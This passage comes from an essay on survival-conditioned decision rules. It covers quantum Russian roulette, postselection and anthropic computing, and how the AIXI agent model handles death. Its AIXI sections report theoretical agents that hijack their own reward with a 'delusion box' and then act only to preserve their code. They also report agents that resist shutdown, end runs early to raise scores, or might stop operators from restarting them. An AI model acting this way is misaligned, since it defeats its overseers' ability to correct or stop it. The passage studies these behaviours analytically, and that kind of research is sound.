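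Turchin's other answer is that some values do not depend on measure. In his example, a mother needs $1,000 for her child's treatment and considers entering a lottery that will kill her if she loses. If she wins in a tenth of the worlds, the child has neither a mother nor the treatment in the other nine-tenths. She cares about the child in all the worlds, so she should not play. A person who cares only about what she will feel could ignore the worlds in which she feels nothing. Turchin links these attitudes to causal and evidential decision theory. The link is doubtful, because an agent can follow either theory and still count the outcomes in which she dies.

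Turchin doesn't know whether multiverse immortality is true, so he suggests giving it a probability of about 1/2. Suppose cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, has a 0.1% chance of working, and a person has a one-in-a-million chance of living until 2100 without it. If she signs up, branches where cryonics worked will make up about 99.9% of the weight of all branches where she reaches 2100. Turchin infers that her chance of success rises from 0.1% to 50%. He similarly argues that a cancer patient who believes in this kind of immortality should prefer risky surgery that leads to either a cure or death over long and painful chemotherapy.

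The figure of 50% combines two kinds of uncertainty. The size of the universe is a factual question, so a person can give it a probability. But Turchin says that the condition about copies is about how to make decisions and is not a factual claim. However large the universe is, cryonics in this example preserves her in only 0.1% of the cases in which she signs up. If she cares about that share, she should pay for cryonics only if a 0.1% chance of revival is worth the price.

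## How survival-conditioned choice handles lethal gambles

How much branch weight a person is willing to lose may be a matter of preference, but some preferences are hard to act on consistently. Survival-conditioned choice has the same defects as a guide to action whether there is one world or many, although its defenders can answer one of these defects better if there are many.

### When each agent accepts

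Let death have a value of 0 and a safe option a value of B. A gamble kills the agent with probability *d* and otherwise gives it a life worth G, prize included. An agent that maximises ordinary expected utility accepts the gamble when:

(1 − *d*)G > B

A survival-conditioned agent accepts a lethal gamble whenever life with the prize (G) is worth more than the safe life (B), for any probability of death *d* below 1. Suppose the safe life is worth 9, the life with the prize is worth 10, and death is worth 0. An agent that maximizes ordinary expected value accepts a risk of death of up to 10%, while a survival-conditioned agent accepts even a risk of 99.9999%.

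When *d* is exactly 1, there are no surviving outcomes to average, so the gamble has no score. If the chance of survival is even one in a trillion, its score is 10. The agent's choice can therefore depend on whether its chance of survival is zero or extremely small, and no realistic evidence could settle that question.

The rule can also favour an option that is never better than the alternative and almost always worse. Suppose a lottery ticket gives its owner a one-in-a-million chance of a life worth 2, and otherwise a life worth 1. The ticket scores just over 1. Now add a device that painlessly kills the owner if the ticket loses. The score rises to 2, even though the device does not change the chance of winning or the value of a win, and replaces a life worth 1 with death whenever the ticket loses.

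### A plan the agent abandons

An agent can also make a plan by this rule and then use the same rule to abandon it. Consider three options:

| Option | Chance of survival | Value if the agent survives |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.001 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 9 |
| C | 1 | 0 |

Offered X or Y, the agent picks X, because 10 is more than 9. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent will face that choice or simply receive C, and the agent makes its plan before the toss. The two plans score:

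plan to take X: (0.5 × 0.001 × 10 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5) ≈ 0.01

plan to take Y: (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0) ÷ 1 = 4.5

The agent therefore plans to take Y. But if the coin gives it the choice, it compares 10 with 9 and takes X. It has learned only the result of the toss, which its plan already accounted for.

The reversal happens because X leaves so few survivors. Under the plan to take X, the agent received C in about 1,000 of every 1,001 surviving outcomes, by probability, which pulls the average down almost to zero. After the toss, C is no longer possible and drops out of the average, so X's low chance of survival no longer lowers the average for X. Before the toss, the agent would give up almost 4.49 in every outcome to force itself to take Y later. The reversal occurs whenever C is worth less than about 8.998, so C need not be as bad as death. An agent that maximises ordinary expected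 utility prefers Y both before and after the toss.

Mathematicians have found the same problem without considering many worlds. *Conditional Optimal Stopping* (2019) studies an agent that decides when to stop a random process. The agent wants the highest average payoff given that some event occurs, and its stopping time affects whether the event occurs. An agent that works out its best strategy at the start may later find that the strategy is no longer best, a problem economists call time inconsistency.

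The work builds on a problem introduced by P.-L. Lions, in which a controller steers a randomly moving object and counts only the paths that stay inside a given region. *Non-standard Stochastic Control with Nonlinear Feynman-Kac Costs* (2023) connects this problem to foraging, where the quantity of interest is an individual's average resources at a given time if it is still alive. This average covers only the survivors, so it could be the same even if a strategy left a thousand times fewer of them.

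### Whether the agent may reject independence

The agent's preferences violate *independence*, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, as stated in the forum post *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer a gamble that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise to one that gives B with probability *p* and C otherwise. In the example, where A is X, B is Y and *p* is 1/2, the agent prefers X to Y but reverses its preference when each is combined with C.

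According to the post, the axiom is appealing because only one possible world is actual, so what happens in the others should not affect what you want in this one. The post argues that this justification fails when you are uncertain about where in the world you are, because both possible locations exist.

In its example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the copy. If you want to be sure that at least one of you gets a vaccine that works, you should press C. Whether vaccine A is good for you to get depends on what the other one gets, so you cannot value the two results separately and then average them.

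This gives a defender of survival-conditioned choice her best reply. If many worlds is true, the branch with C is as real as the branch with the choice. A person who wants her future selves to have a high average quality of life can reasonably let the existence of some of them affect what she wants for the others. Price similarly describes the whole collection of branches as something new for people to care about. The defender can't give this reply if there is only one world, because C is then only something that might have happened.

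However, if the branch with C is real, it is still real after the coin lands, so it should still count when the agent chooses between X and Y. One commenter on the post proposes that agents evaluate whole strategies instead of individual actions. Such an agent will take Y, as it planned, but it no longer accepts every lethal gamble in which G exceeds B.

To see what it does accept, suppose that nearly all the agent's weight is on branches that its choice cannot affect, and that life on those branches has an average value of A. An option with survival chance *s* and value *v* then raises the overall average in proportion to:

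*s* × (*v* − A)

Death leaves the average, A, unchanged, so the agent in effect treats death as worth A. She prefers X to Y only if A is above about 8.999. If A is 1, she avoids lethal gambles much as other people do. If A is 9.5, she would rather die than live a life worth 9, because that life would lower the average. The defender must also decide how far back to go when counting the agent's other selves. Those who branched off this morning may have a different average from those who branched off ten years ago, and the rule doesn't specify a starting point.

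The agent could instead apply the rule separately at each stage. X then counts as 10 in the agent's planning, so the plan to take X scores 5 and beats the plan to take Y. The agent plans to take X and does so, which removes the inconsistency. But the coin and X together are equivalent to a single gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.0005, C with probability 0.5 and death otherwise. This gamble scores about 0.01 when treated as one stage and 5 when treated as two. The agent's choices would therefore depend on how it divides events into stages, even when the outcomes and their probabilities are the same.

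### Quantum Russian roulette

The best-known lethal gamble of this kind comes from Christian Szegedy's forum post *quantum russian roulette*. Sixteen people each deposit $50,000 and receive a different four-digit binary code. An organiser drugs them to sleep and tosses a quantum coin four times. The player whose code comes up takes all the money, and the organiser painlessly kills the others. Szegedy assumes that the players have no families or close friends. As he describes it, each player experiences only going into a room and waking up $750,000 richer.

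The risk of death is 15/16. A player following the ordinary rule should join only if life with $800,000 is more than 16 times as good as life with $50,000. A player following the survival-conditioned rule should join if it is better at all. The average money per player, counting the dead as having none, is $50,000 whether or not they play. One commenter concludes that the game merely redistributes value among a player's future selves, in a way most people would call unjust, and so can at best break even. That is right if only money matters, but if life has value apart from the money, the players lose on the ordinary calculation.

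Another commenter thinks the game refutes average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. The commenter says this view implies that we should kill everyone below the average and repeat this until only the happiest person is left. Others object that in any human society the killings would make the survivors miserable. That gives average utilitarians a reason to reject the killings in practice, but Szegedy's players are asleep and have no friends, which is meant to exclude such effects.

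Vladimir Nesov, a participant in the discussion, argued that many worlds makes no moral difference to the game. The expected utility calculation is the same whether the sixteen outcomes are real branches or mere possibilities, and it has no term for the comforting thought that everyone survives somewhere. He suggested replacing the quantum coin with a "logical coin" taken from the digits of pi. If the players use a distant base-16 digit that nobody has computed, each still has a 1/16 chance of winning as far as anyone knows, but the digit is the same on every branch, so fifteen of them will lose on every branch.

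Szegedy replied that the pi version would be much more frightening, because he gives a large negative value to certain death. Survival-conditioned choice scores both games the same, since the player averages only over the possibilities in which she lives. Szegedy's preference instead treats death as a loss only when no branch contains a survivor. But some branches of the pi game will contain a loser who survived because the equipment failed, so hardly any death would count as a loss unless he also sets a minimum weight or quality for survival.

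*MWI, weird quantum experiments and future-directed continuity of conscious experience*, a forum reply to Szegedy, suggests that the game is tempting because people picture their future as a branching tree in which exactly one successor at each fork is "really me" and the others are lookalikes. On this picture, the line of real selves never ends, so it must lead to the winner, and those who die are all lookalikes. The reply rejects this picture because the brain process that produces a sense of self can be duplicated, and nothing makes one copy the real one.

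In one commenter's version, the organisers freeze all sixteen contestants before the coin tosses and revive only the winner, so there is no line of conscious successors to follow during the tosses. It still matters to most people that the other fifteen will never wake up.

The debate also shows how the choice between one stage and several affects predictions. Suppose the killing fails with probability ε and leaves the loser injured. A commenter on the reply calculates the share of a player's surviving weight on which she has won:

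(1/16) ÷ (1/16 + 15/16 × ε)

If ε is one in a thousand, about 98.5% of her surviving weight belongs to winners. Another participant thought that the losing branches should keep their full weight after the coin tosses, and that this weight then passes to the few losers who survive. That method gives a player a 15/16 probability of waking up injured, however reliable the equipment, unless it is perfect. David Lewis's warning about surviving in a terrible state would then apply to almost any such game. The first method rescales once at the end and the second after each event, as in the two scores for the coin and X.

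### Goals beyond one's own experience

Szegedy assumes that the players have no families, which excludes the most common reason for refusing. A person can care about what happens on the branches where she is dead, as with Papineau's garden.

Suppose a person applies the survival-conditioned rule to her own experiences but also wants to finish a book. The finished book is worth *k* to her, and nobody else can write it. Taking X gives her a score of 10 for her experiences but only a 0.001 chance of finishing the book. Taking Y gives her 9 and the book for certain. She should take Y if:

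9 + *k* > 10 + 0.001*k*

This holds whenever *k* is greater than about 1.001, so a moderate concern for the book outweighs the larger prize. The book gives her no reason to avoid X if someone else would finish it anyway. A person who plays quantum Russian roulette to raise money for charity gains nothing either. The charity gets $800,000 with probability 1/16 instead of $50,000 for certain, and on most branches it loses a donor.

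Price argues that survival has no special place in such calculations. He imagines someone making a decision that will affect a group of children, whose total happiness she wants to maximize. She then learns that she will be reincarnated as one of them. She could consider only the child she will become, but rationality does not require her to, and if she still cares about them all, the news does not change her choice. The same is true of someone who learns that she will continue on only some of the branches her decision affects.

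An agent whose goals all lie outside its own experience values survival only as a means. If it wants as many trees planted as possible, a branch where it dies and no trees grow is a failure, and an agent that ignores such branches will overestimate how many trees its choices produce. It could still accept a lethal gamble, for example if its death led to more trees than its life would, but its reason would be what happens after its death, which the survival-conditioned rule excludes.

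### When a whole population gambles

Quantum Russian roulette makes a winner richer only because other people are still there to produce goods, and most of those people are gone if everybody plays. A commenter on *quantum russian roulette* imagines everyone in a society joining groups of sixteen. On every branch, the population falls to a sixteenth of its size. Production per person may fall even further, since the winners will want to retire, and the survivors could end up poorer in real terms. The commenter adds, not very seriously, that this might be why astronomers have found no signals from other civilisations.

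Now suppose everyone shares the same fate. A quantum device has sixteen equally weighted outcomes. One benefits the whole world, and the other fifteen painlessly kill everybody at once. The fatal outcomes leave nobody to grieve, and in the good outcome the survivors keep their friends and their economy. With a population of 8 billion, the expected number of survivors is 500 million, the same as if everyone played in groups of sixteen.

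A person who cares only about her own experiences, and only where she survives, should prefer the shared gamble. Someone who wants humanity to continue should think it far worse, at least if there is only one world. Playing in groups is certain to leave about 500 million people alive, whereas the shared gamble has a 15/16 chance of ending the species. If many worlds is true, humanity continues on some branch either way, but after the shared gamble it is absent from branches with 15/16 of the total weight. When everyone dies together, no one is left to mourn, but this answers only the objection that killing people causes grief.

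The satirical paper *Quantum Suicide in Many-Worlds Implies P=NP* (Baumann and Rolandi, 2026), dated 1 April, extends the shared gamble to every observer in the universe, proposing to solve hard computational problems by threatening them all. These problems are in the class NP, which means a computer can quickly check a proposed solution even if finding one seems to take far longer. Factorising a large number is an example, since anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. P is the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, and whether P equals NP is one of the main open questions in computer science.

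In the proposed procedure, a quantum computer prepares a superposition of every possible answer, written as strings of *n* bits, and a checking circuit marks the correct one. A "doomsday channel" then kills all observers on every branch where the answer is wrong. The survivors read off the solution and agree that computationally hard problems are easy to solve. Baumann and Rolandi point out that the procedure avoids exponential runtime only by killing observers on exponentially many branches.

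Tegmark's experiment leaves onlookers who remain unconvinced, but in this one nobody is left alive where the procedure failed, so all the survivors agree that it worked. Yet the branch with the right answer has a weight of only 1/2^*n*, the same as if the computer had guessed at random and nobody had died.

### Computing by discarding failures

The joke has a serious counterpart in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. *Postselection* means discarding every run of a computation in which a chosen event does not occur. A real experimenter must carry out the failed runs before discarding them, so finding one correct string among 2^100 by guessing would take about 10^30 runs on average. In *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what a quantum computer could do if it could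 postselect without carrying out the discarded runs.

He also uses the term "anthropic computing" for arrangements in which a computer's output affects whether the user exists. His *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* gives the example of a user who randomly guesses true or false for each variable in a logical formula and dies if the guess does not make the formula true. If she survives, she has found a solution.

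If the formula has no solution, this procedure kills her everywhere. Aaronson therefore has the user do nothing with probability 1/2^(2*n*), where *n* is the number of variables, and guess the rest of the time. If there is at least one solution, survivors who guessed correctly outnumber those who did nothing by roughly 2^*n* to 1. A survivor who did nothing can therefore be almost certain that the formula has no solution.

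This would need impossibly reliable equipment. With 100 variables and one solution, the branches with a correct guess have a total weight of about 8 × 10^−31. If the equipment fails to kill once in a billion times, the branches where someone survives because of a failure outweigh those with a correct guess by about 10^21 to 1. Someone who expected to survive should therefore expect to find that the equipment had failed and the answer was wrong.

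Aaronson proves that a quantum computer with perfect postselection could efficiently solve exactly the problems in a class called PP, which go beyond finding solutions. A typical one is to decide whether a formula is true for most of its possible settings. Random sampling doesn't help if the number of true settings is just one short of half.

His method starts with a superposition of all 2^*n* settings, of which *s* make the formula true. Postselection reduces this to a single quantum bit whose two amplitudes are in the ratio 2^*n* − *s* to *s*. A further step, again with postselection, produces a bit with amplitudes proportional to:

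*s* and *r* × (2^*n* − 2*s*)

The programmer can choose the positive number *r*. If *s* is less than half of 2^*n*, both amplitudes are positive, and some choice of *r* makes them almost equal. If *s* is half or more, the second amplitude is zero or negative, so no choice of *r* makes them equal. The programmer can find out which case holds by trying 2*n* + 1 values of *r* and repeating the measurement at each. Discarding unwanted outcomes magnifies a difference of one setting in 2^*n* enough for a few measurements to detect it.

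*Computational complexity of the landscape I* explains that an anthropic computer differs from an ordinary quantum computer only in using conditional probabilities instead of absolute ones. Researchers believe that even an anthropic computer could not efficiently solve some problems, such as deciding whether a player has a winning strategy in Go on boards of any size.

Aaronson also shows that small changes to quantum mechanics would have a similar effect. If the probability of an outcome depended on some power of its amplitude other than the square, a quantum computer could simulate postselection and solve PP problems efficiently. He considers such computing power extravagant, and suggests this may explain why the Born rule uses the square. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, he considers making it a principle of physics that no device can efficiently solve the hardest problems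 in NP. He says anyone who accepts that principle should also reject anthropic reasoning that allows arbitrary conditioning on one's own existence.

The principle is a conjecture, so the argument is not a proof, but it is a good reason to doubt that a person about to run the procedure should expect to see the answer. She would be claiming a power that no known physical process provides. The argument does not refute someone who agrees that her chance of seeing the answer is about 10^−30 and does not mind dying otherwise. For a formula with 100 variables, the ordinary rule would justify the risk only if the solution made her life about 10^30 times better, while the survival-conditioned rule requires only that it make her life slightly better.

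## Death and survival in the AIXI model of an artificial agent

A designer could accidentally build survival-conditioned choice into an artificial agent through the routine step of making its probabilities sum to one. This can happen in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000.

At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives a percept, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. It does not know what environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. Each starts with a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so simple environments count for more. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected total of future rewards, usually counting later rewards for less. No computer could carry out this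 calculation, but theorists use AIXI as a standard for what an agent could do with unlimited computing power.

### Why some probability is missing

A program may predict percepts for a while and then compute forever without producing the next one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can pick out the programs that avoid this, so AIXI has to consider both kinds.

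As a result, its model is a *semimeasure*, a function that resembles a probability distribution except that its values may sum to less than one. If an environment gives one percept a probability of 0.5 and the only other percept a probability of 0.4, then 0.1 is missing. This shortfall is the *measure loss*. For an environment ν, a history *h* and an action *a*, it is:

L(*h*, *a*) = 1 − sum of ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) over all percepts *e*

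Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret measure loss as the chance that the agent dies. AIXI chooses each action from a history that ends in a percept, so if no percept arrives, the agent never acts again. This definition can represent any sequence of death probabilities, because for each sequence there is a semimeasure with exactly those losses.

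One could instead model death as a permanent state. Martin and colleagues take an environment with measure loss and assign the missing probability to a special percept, which carries a reward of 0 and repeats forever whatever the agent does. The probabilities now sum to one, and every plan keeps the same expected reward because the added outcomes contribute nothing to it. A reward-maximising agent therefore behaves identically in both environments, so AIXI acts as if death had a reward of 0, even though nobody specified that value.

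### A choice between 0.9 and a 1% chance of 1

Suppose AIXI must choose once between a safe action, which gives a reward of 0.9, and a risky action, which gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise kills the agent. The risky action has a measure loss of 0.99 and is worth 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, so AIXI chooses the safe action.

A mathematician who wants probabilities that sum to one can *normalize* the model, dividing the probability of each percept by the total probability of all percepts:

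ν_norm(*e* | *h*, *a*) = ν(*e* | *h*, *a*) ÷ sum of ν(*e*′ | *h*, *a*) over all percepts *e*′

For the risky action, this gives 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1. The agent now compares 0.9 with a certain reward of 1, so it accepts a 99% risk of death. Its choice is survival-conditioned because the normalized model contains no outcome in which it dies, even though nobody has told it to disregard its death.

The standard method, which Ray Solomonoff introduced for predicting sequences, repeats the division at every step. It therefore corresponds to applying the survivors-only rule stage by stage. This avoids inconsistency over time, but it makes choices depend on how the designer splits events into steps.

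An older definition of AIXI's value treats death in almost the opposite way. As Leike and Hutter explain in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), it counts only histories in which the agent survives forever, but does not divide by their probability. An action that gives a reward of 1 and then ends the environment is worth nothing, because the agent's death cancels the reward it has already received. If every plan eventually ends in death, every plan has a value of zero. Martin and colleagues use a later definition that counts each reward when it arrives.

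### When death becomes the best outcome

Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices, since every option loses the same amount. Here it reverses the decision even without normalization. The safe action is now worth −0.1. The risky action is worth 0, because the reward is 0 if the agent survives and death is still worth 0, so AIXI takes it. The designer could prevent this by adding an explicit death state with a reward of −1, which would make the risky action worth −0.99.

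Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative and an action that is certain to kill it at once is available, the agent takes it. Both results hold because certain death has a value of exactly 0, which makes it worse than any action with a positive value and better than any with a negative value.

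The first theorem applies only when death is certain. The agent still accepts a smaller risk of death for a large enough reward, like any agent that maximises expected utility.

### What AIXI learns by staying alive

AIXI does not know its environment, so it must also estimate how likely it is to die. Martin and colleagues compare a dangerous environment with its normalized version, which never kills the agent but gives all percepts the same relative probabilities. They assume that AIXI considers both.

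If AIXI survives a step at which the dangerous environment would have killed it with probability *d*, it multiplies the odds of that environment against its non-lethal twin by 1 − *d*. AIXI therefore updates fully on its survival. Injuries and near misses cannot move the odds back, because they are equally likely in the twin. Only AIXI's death would favour the dangerous environment, and AIXI cannot learn from that.

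Suppose the true environment kills AIXI with probability 0.1 at each step, and AIXI initially considers this environment and its twin equally likely. It first estimates a 5% risk of dying at the next step. After ten steps its estimate is about 2.6%, and after 50 steps it is about 1 in 2,000, although the true risk is still 10%.

Martin and colleagues prove that if the true environment is computable, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death at the next step tends to zero along its actual history, whatever the true risk. They find this counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect.

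However, the result does not show that the update is faulty. In the example, only about one in 194 agents in the dangerous environment would survive 50 steps, so these misled survivors are rare, like the owners of deadly devices who survive ten uses.

The initial weights also affect how quickly AIXI becomes confident. If the safe twin needs a program 20 bits longer than the dangerous environment does, AIXI starts with odds of about a million to one against the twin. At a true risk of 10% per step, it would have to survive 132 steps before it assigned the twin a higher probability than the dangerous environment.

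The estimate tends to zero only for the actions AIXI takes. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can stay on a safe path or jump off a cliff to certain death. If rewards are positive, AIXI never jumps. As long as it stays on the path, an environment with a deadly cliff and one with a harmless cliff produce the same percepts, so its beliefs about the cliff do not change. It can become sure that it will live forever while still believing that a jump would kill it.

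For example, suppose a jump from a deadly cliff kills with probability 0.99, and AIXI assigns equal probability to the cliff being deadly or harmless. However long it stays on the path, it will estimate a 49.5% risk of death from jumping. If it jumped and survived, the odds would become 100 to 1 in favor of a harmless cliff, and its estimate of the risk of jumping again would fall to just under 1%.

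### Normalizing the mixture or each environment

AIXI's overall model is a mixture, the weighted sum of the predictions of all the environments it considers. Normalizing either the finished mixture or each environment before mixing removes the measure loss. Both methods give probabilities that sum to one, but the choice between them affects what the agent learns from survival.

In the mixture, the weight of an environment depends on how probable it made the agent's whole history, including its survival. Normalizing the finished mixture changes the prediction of the next percept but not these weights. The agent therefore still updates fully on its past survival, and disregards death only when it predicts the future.

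If the designer normalizes each environment first, survival is certain at every step in every environment. This is within-hypothesis conditioning, so the agent learns nothing from surviving and disregards its future death.

To see the difference, suppose that the agent has survived ten uses of the device that is either harmless or kills its user half the time. Only the eleventh use brings a reward, which is 1 if the device is harmless and 3 if it is deadly and the agent survives.

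| Model | Probability that the device is deadly | Value of the eleventh use | Value if the agent knew the device was deadly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not normalized | 1/1025 | 1.0005 | 1.5 |
| Finished mixture normalized | 1/1025 | 1.001 | 3 |
| Each environment normalized | 1/2 | 2 | 3 |

If the alternative were a safe reward of 1.8, only the agent that normalizes each environment would use the device. Both normalized agents would use the device if they knew it was deadly.

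Normalization has an advantage when an agent only has to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, discuss bit sequences in which every second bit copies the one before it and an adversary chooses the others. A normalized universal mixture always learns this pattern, while an unnormalized one can fail to.

Normalizing is enough for a predictor judged only on the bits that appear. But an agent's action can affect whether there is a next percept, and normalizing removes that effect from the calculation.

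### Missing probability as ignorance

The death interpretation assumes that a program that gets stuck correctly describes an environment that stops, but the program may just be a poor predictor. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that measure loss tends to match a chance of death. They propose treating measure loss as ignorance instead, so that the agent expects to receive some percept but has no information about which.

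Such an agent has a set of probability distributions, one for each way of dividing the missing probability among possible futures. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that values each option by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it. They calculate this value with the Choquet integral, a version of expected value that works even when probabilities do not add up in the usual way.

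If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is that the missing probability leads to a reward of 0 at every later step, which gives the same result as the death interpretation. Otherwise, the two interpretations can lead to different choices. The table compares them for the earlier choice, assuming that rewards originally range from 0 to 1.

| Treatment of the missing 0.99 | Safe, original rewards | Risky, original rewards | Safe, after subtracting 1 | Risky, after subtracting 1 |
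|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Normalized away | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Ignorance, worst case | 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.1 | −0.99 |

The pessimistic agent plays safe in both cases, because its worst case falls along with the other rewards.

But its pessimism does not always protect it. In an environment that Wyeth and Hutter call "perilous", one action gives a reward of 1 at each step. The other gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 1/2 chance that the environment ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step *t* is multiplied by 1/2^*t*. Always taking the safe action is therefore worth 1, while always taking the perilous one is worth 2/3 if ending means death and 2 if the agent normalizes.

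The lowest possible reward in this environment is 1. A pessimistic agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance therefore assumes it will receive at least 1 at every step after the environment ends. This makes the perilous action worth 4/3, so the agent prefers it. If the missing probability is a chance of death, the agent has accepted a lethal gamble because the worst case it considered was better than death.

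Wyeth and Hutter say that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism and that there might be a sound philosophical argument for some kind of normalization. They also generalize AIXI so that a designer can assign a value to any history that ends. The designer then has to choose the value of death explicitly.

### Agents that the environment can rewrite

*Death and Suicide* models death as the end of the agent's percepts. An earlier paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), models it as damage to the agent's program. The program is part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it, and an infinitely fast outside device runs whatever program is there. The agent is mortal because the environment can replace its program with one that no longer pursues its goal.

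Observations continue after the original program is replaced, so this kind of death causes no measure loss, and normalization would not hide it. When planning, the original program can predict futures in which a different program is in control and will earn less reward.

Ring and Orseau also give the agent a "delusion box", which lets it alter its own observations, including its reward. They argue that a reward-maximising agent will use the box to set its reward to the maximum once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of *r* without the box, it will do this by the time its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is 2/3 when *r* is 0.5.

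Once the agent controls its reward, the main threat to that reward is losing its program. Ring and Orseau consider a simplified case in which the program can only be replaced by one that always sets the reward to 0. They argue that the best reward-maximising agent then behaves exactly like a "survival agent", whose sole aim is to preserve its original code. They expect similar behaviour in more realistic cases, but most of their arguments are informal.

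A survival agent can also become too cautious to learn. In one environment, taking action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step, and then the environment restores it. Once the agent is sufficiently convinced of this, it never takes action 0 again, so it would not find out if the action later became harmless. AIXI's view of the cliff is equally fixed, but this agent has direct evidence of the danger because it has already lost its program and had it restored.

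One agent in the paper seeks knowledge and, unlike some of the others, does not come to care only about survival. It still has a reason to explore, because it would learn nothing new by feeding itself observations it had chosen. It avoids damage because a damaged program could not choose informative actions.

### From AIXI to real systems

Martin and colleagues warn that computable agents may behave differently from the ones in their theorems. AIXI is also separate from its environment, so nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures*, Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think that the game is simulating him.

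A forum essay, *The Problem with AIXI*, objects that any computable approximation of AIXI would be a physical object that its environment could drastically affect. The essay lists "immortalism" among the signs that AIXI's design does not account for this. Measure loss partly answers the objection, since AIXI can consider an environment that stops producing percepts if a heavy weight falls on its computer. But no observation AIXI could survive to make would directly favour this environment over an otherwise identical one in which the weight does no damage.

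AIXI might still protect its computer if it had seen heavy objects crush other computers and the simplest program that fit those observations applied the same rule to its own. AIXI favors simple programs because of its initial weights, which depend on the programming language the designer uses to measure program length. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or malicious choice of language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Its assessment of untested dangers is therefore less objective than the theorems about its actual history may suggest.

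Those theorems also assume that the true environment is among those that AIXI considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that this fails if the environment contains another AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, a version that avoids this problem by extending the class of environments but still assumes unlimited computing power.

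The arithmetic of rewards applies to computable systems too. If a system's score is the sum of its rewards until a run ends, everything after the end counts as 0. When the remaining rewards are likely to be negative, the system can improve its score by ending the run early. A team also makes a survival-conditioned choice if it compares robot controllers by their average results on completed trials and ignores how many robots each controller destroyed.

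Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might deliberately use negative rewards. An agent with a goal may resist people who try to switch it off, which researchers call the *shutdown problem*. An agent that received only negative rewards would instead have a reason to destroy itself as soon as it could, perhaps before it could improve itself to a dangerous level.

They call the proposal tentative and acknowledge that such an agent would also be dangerous. If it expected its operators to restart it, it would have a reason to stop them. Each time it survived an attempt to destroy itself, it would become less confident that the method worked and might try something more destructive.

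## Whether experience or reflection would correct the agent

An agent that believes it cannot die will never remember being wrong about this, because it has survived every danger it remembers. If it gave survival a probability of 1 each time, its record of forecasts looks perfect. AIXI approaches the same confidence by ordinary updating, since its estimate of its risk of death falls towards zero for as long as it lives.

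An agent that learns nothing from survival is just as hard to correct, although its forecasts look worse. It puts the risk of death at 1/4 for each use of the device, so after a hundred uses its record contains a hundred such forecasts and no deaths. A weather forecaster who gave a 25% chance of rain on each of a hundred dry days would suspect a mistake. The agent does not, because it thinks its record could never have contained a death.

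Mallah argues that experience has already refuted immortality, but his argument works only against survival without loss of measure. He compares theories by the share of conscious moments in which someone makes a given observation, and he applies this to time as well as to measurements. If people lived for a million years with undiminished measure, only one in 10,000 of their moments would come before the age of 100. Someone younger than that would have evidence of 10,000 to 1 in favour of a theory on which everybody dies at 100 over this one. But a believer in quantum immortality can accept that her measure falls each time she might have died. Most of her moments, weighted by measure, then belong to an ordinary lifespan, so her age is little evidence either way.

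### The deaths of other people

The agent already expects to see other people die. As Tegmark accepts, many worlds and its main rivals agree about what onlookers will see, so other people's deaths are no evidence against her belief that she will always find herself alive.

If a thousand believers each play ten rounds of quantum Russian roulette, with even odds of dying in each round, onlookers should expect about one to survive. A commenter on *No Anthropic Evidence* jokes that you have never met anyone who tried quantum suicide and then reported success. With each round, the survivors become more confident, though onlookers see fewer of them left.

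In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien considers whether this makes them irrational, since people who risk their lives for trivial gains will often fail to achieve their goals. He replies that this objection assumes they want to survive on every branch. This reply is fair for someone who values only the futures in which she lives, but it does not excuse an error about how often players die.

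Other people's deaths can correct errors of that kind. Suppose ten strangers each have a device known to be of the same type as the agent's, and each uses it once. If one of them dies, the agent's device is deadly, however often the agent has survived. If all ten live, the probability that it is deadly falls from 1/2 to 1/1025. This holds even for an agent that refuses to learn from its own survival, because it could have seen a stranger die. Such an agent treats ten survivals by strangers as strong evidence of safety and ten of its own as no evidence, although the devices are of the same type.

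A long run of survivals can also support the hypothesis that something is protecting the agent. Suppose Tegmark's experimenter initially sees a one-in-a-billion chance that a hidden mechanism jams the gun whenever her head is in front of it. After 60 harmless rounds, the mechanism is about a billion times as probable as luck, if these are the only two possibilities. Her assistant, who saw the same rounds, should agree. The mechanism would make the next round safe too, whereas under the anthropic shadow a history of narrow escapes is supposed to be a reason for fear. Many worlds does not supply such a mechanism, because a branch with 60 harmless rounds has a weight of only 1/2^60.

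### Survivors who come to expect survival

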